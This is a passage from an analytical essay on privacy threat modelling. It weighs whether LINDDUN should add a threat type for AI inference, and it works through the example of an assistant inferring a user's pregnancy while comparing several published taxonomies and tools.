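*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that some AI threats cannot be located on a data flow diagram. It focuses on attacks on trained models, such as membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive features of the training data. It argues that these risks come from a model's behavior and don't correspond to any particular flow or component.

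Savaliya and colleagues' tool gives a language model two reference lists, one of LINDDUN's seven threat types and one of AI-specific threats from about 30 publications. For each data flow on a diagram, the tool retrieves the seven most relevant passages from the lists and has the model name the threats that apply. They tried the tool on a face authentication system and a self-driving car, using two language models.

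PriMod4AI's design makes little use of the argument about location. The tool still goes through the diagram one flow at a time. The team listed AI-specific threats separately, but assigned each to the closest of LINDDUN's seven types instead of adding an eighth. For example, in the face authentication system, the tool classified the possible reconstruction of someone's facial features as disclosure.

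The guess about Ana is also easier to locate than an attack on training data, because it arises at a process that the diagram already shows. Analysts who start from the individual flows may miss it, but that is more a reason to change the order of their work than to change the threat types.

Savaliya and colleagues had no expert list of the AI-specific threats in either system, so they compared the two language models with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for face authentication and 0.69 for the car. They first merged threat names that shared more than a fifth of their distinct words. This rule would merge "model inversion attack" with "model extraction attack" (copying a model), so it may have inflated the agreement. Given the same lists, one model identified 11 kinds of AI-specific threat in the car and the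 other identified 7, so adding entries to a list doesn't guarantee that everyone who uses it will find the same threats.

### Whether inference needs different countermeasures

Bellemans and colleagues argue that much of the existing advice on countermeasures doesn't suit generative AI. They reason from an example and report no experiment. In the example, a human resources chatbot makes up a fact about an employee, who can't have it corrected because no record of it exists.

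Al-Momani and colleagues made flowcharts to help engineers choose defenses for LINDDUN threats. Engineers using them consider questions such as whether a system needs all the attributes it uses, and whether less sensitive ones could replace them. They can answer these questions only for attributes that somebody decided to collect. The first defense recommended in the flowcharts is to minimize data, but engineers can't leave out a fact that doesn't exist until the model generates it.

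Bellemans and colleagues don't discuss attribute inference, but part of their argument applies to it. Nobody at the company decided to collect "is pregnant" as an attribute, and if the assistant guesses again for each task, Ana has no record to correct.

One important difference is that an invented fact may have no source in the system, whereas the guess about Ana comes from messages and appointments the assistant collected. If the assistant could see only the times when Ana is busy, it would not have the clinic visit as a clue. Minimizing data therefore still works against inference, provided someone has recognized which items are clues.

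Other defenses are more specific to inference, such as checking drafts with a second model like the recipient in *InferPriv*. Removing identifiers, a common defense against linking, wouldn't protect Ana because the assistant has to know whose trip it is moving. Al-Momani and colleagues' flowchart for protecting attributes mentions only encryption in general, and encryption can't stop an assistant from drawing conclusions from mail it has to read.

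Analysts who classify the guess as linking will also find few reusable designs to choose from. Al-Momani and colleagues, cited by Bellemans and colleagues, later counted 59 reusable privacy designs for processes such as informing people and only 19 for protecting the data itself.

Inference thus partly passes the countermeasure test. But Bellemans and colleagues recommend choosing defenses according to the cause of a threat, because advice for a whole threat type is too coarse even for the existing seven. An eighth type for inference would have the same problem, because it would include guesses from a stored memory, from a photograph and from an agent's outgoing message, and each would need a different defense.

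The available defenses also depend on what the company controls. A company that rents a model can't change how the provider trained it, but can limit what goes into the prompt and check the output. A new threat characteristic could record these limits on control beside the threat, so this criterion favors refining the trees over adding a type.

### Agreeing where to file a guess

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether people can sort AI privacy threats consistently. The researchers started from Solove's taxonomy and tested it against past incidents from a database curated by journalism professionals. In August 2023 the database had 1,049 entries, 364 of them with a privacy label. Removing those that didn't involve AI or a privacy risk to users left 310. A random sample of 69 entries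 without the label added 11 more, for a total of 321.

Two coders worked through 132 of the incidents, revising the definitions until they agreed. They then coded another 65 separately, with an average kappa of 0.94, and one of them coded the remaining 124. The team concluded that AI had created or worsened the privacy risk in 298 incidents (93%).

"Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks" lists 12 categories. Eleven come from Solove's privacy taxonomy, and the new one is physiognomy, which means inferring someone's personality, emotions or social traits from physical attributes such as their face or voice. The paper places 27 incidents in this category, including one in which insurers and lenders used software that was supposed to detect deception from people's voices.

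Lee and colleagues already had a category for inference, so this is not a precedent for adding one. They define aggregation as combining data about a person to make inferences beyond what is explicit in the data. They found 49 incidents of it, including an Argentine government system that predicted teenage pregnancies from girls' names and addresses. The guess about Ana would also belong in this category.

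They separated physiognomy from aggregation for other reasons. People have some control over what they buy or post, but not over their faces. Judging character from appearance is also a discredited practice, and software that revives it could harm society as well as the person judged. The new category therefore covers inferences with an especially poor basis, but its boundary is debatable, since guessing someone's income from their neighborhood can be just as poorly founded and doesn't involve their appearance.

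The high agreement suggests that trained people can apply such distinctions reliably when they share definitions. Inferred facts still appear in four of the twelve categories: aggregation, physiognomy, exposure (7 of 17 incidents) and disclosure (14 of 45). In one exposure case, a period-tracking app allegedly told Facebook which users intended to become pregnant.

This spread doesn't necessarily mean that the coders were confused, since an incident could belong to several categories, and deriving a fact is a different act from passing it on. But news reports tend to cover harms that somebody noticed, so the database probably contains few inferences that a company made and never revealed. It also predates most assistants with long-term memory.

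*An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024), from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), adapts LINDDUN for the risk assessments that the GDPR requires. It drops non-compliance, on the grounds that an organization can't go ahead with unlawful processing and so has no reason to model its effects. It adds inaccuracy, exclusion, data breach and deception, for a total of ten categories. The agency reported some initial trials but was still working on the threat trees.

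LIINE4DU uses the word "inference" only under identifying, where it means working out who someone is. An analyst would have to file the guess about Ana under linking, as in LINDDUN. A false guess would also fit under inaccuracy, which covers wrong or biased data that could lead to harmful decisions. As in KU Leuven's extension, only false guesses get their own entry.

Analysts who use LINDDUN also classify inferences inconsistently, as when NIST split them between linking and disclosure. Liao and colleagues' table of common attacks groups the study by Staab and colleagues with attacks that reveal what users typed, although the table has a separate entry for derived attributes. A category for inference would reduce this confusion only if it covered making a guess and left sharing that guess to the disclosure category.

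### What a new category would cost

If inference had its own type, an analyst might record the guess about Ana under linking, disclosure, non-compliance and the new type, which would make one problem look like four. Lee and colleagues avoided this kind of overlap by merging two of Solove's categories, distortion and appropriation, because the two always occurred together in their incidents. Inference and linking wouldn't always occur together, at least on the narrow meaning of linking. The forum post about the bairn reveals roughly where its writer lives without anyone matching it to another record. On the wide meaning, which counts general knowledge as something to link with, the new type would duplicate linking.

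Adding an eighth threat type to LINDDUN would lengthen the analyst's checklist. NIST's analysts had 63 combinations to consider, from nine segments and seven types. An eighth type would make that 72, and many of the extra checks would concern parts of a system that only store or forward data. Adding new characteristics instead can be less of a burden. Liao and colleagues tagged theirs by domain, so an analyst can generate trees with only the entries for generative AI, for example.

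Adding a category for inference can make threat counts harder to compare. A company that moved its inference threats from linking to a new category would record fewer linking threats, even if its software hadn't changed. The same word can also mean different things in different taxonomies. Solove, like Lee and colleagues, uses "exclusion" to mean failing to give people notice and control over the use of their data, while the AEPD uses it to mean failing to serve someone adequately or hindering their participation in physical or digital life. Two reports that list the same number of exclusion threats could therefore be describing unrelated problems.

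An eighth type could still be worth adding despite these drawbacks if it led analysts to serious threats that they would otherwise miss. Nine extra checks are a small burden compared with the harm done by a product that reveals pregnancies to employers. But none of these proposals included a comparison of what analysts find with and without a separate type for inference.

### Ana's case under the seven types

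Adding one question at each process that contains a language model would take less work than adding an eighth type. The analyst could ask what someone could work out about a person from everything the process can reach or send, and who would learn it. The table shows what this question would add to an ordinary analysis of Ana's assistant.

| Threat type | What it finds | What it can miss | What the added question would find |
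|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Her nausea question, clinic visit and dinner order come together in the memory or the prompt | What they suggest in combination | A probable pregnancy |
| Identifying | Little, because she signed in under her own name | New facts about a person whose name is known | A health condition attached to a named user |
| Non-repudiation | Logs that prove she asked about nausea | A guess that proves nothing but that she can't easily rebut | The conclusion she may need to deny |
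| Detecting | A refusal or a missing reason that reveals she has something to hide | Ordinary requests that hint at what it is | An aisle seat and fully cooked food as signs of pregnancy |
| Data disclosure | An unnecessary mention of the clinic | Details that look necessary or harmless | What her manager could conclude from the message |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | A saved note that she can't see or correct | A guess that the assistant makes anew each time | What the company should warn her about before she connects her mail |
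| Non-compliance | Use of health data without a valid exception, where the law covers inferred facts | The same guess in a place without such a law | A possible health inference to check against local rules |

Of the threat types, linking and disclosure come closest to covering the whole threat. An experienced analyst might fill in most of the last column using only those two.

Nearly all the entries in that column depend on discovering that the data point to a pregnancy. Once the analyst has written this down, "is pregnant" becomes an item of interest like any other, and the existing types can cover it. The question is therefore most useful before the analyst starts on the seven types. Ana's diagram has only one process with a language model, so the question would add a single step instead of a check at every element.

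The list would still need a limit, because a capable model can infer a huge number of things about anyone. A reasonable limit is the EDPB's idea of a specific and meaningful inference. A pregnancy could affect Ana's rights and interests, so it belongs on the list, while a fondness for Thai food usually doesn't. Analysts could have a language model propose the candidates, because people are bad at predicting what such models can infer. They would have to repeat this whenever the company switched to a stronger model.

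The case for making inference an eighth LINDDUN threat type would be much stronger if busy teams skipped a question about it that had no letter in the acronym. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of ordinary developers the same diagram of Ana's assistant. One group would use LINDDUN as it stands, another would use it with the added question, and the third would use a version with a separate type for inference. The researchers could then count how many people in each group noted that the assistant might infer that Ana is pregnant, and how many false alarms each version produced.
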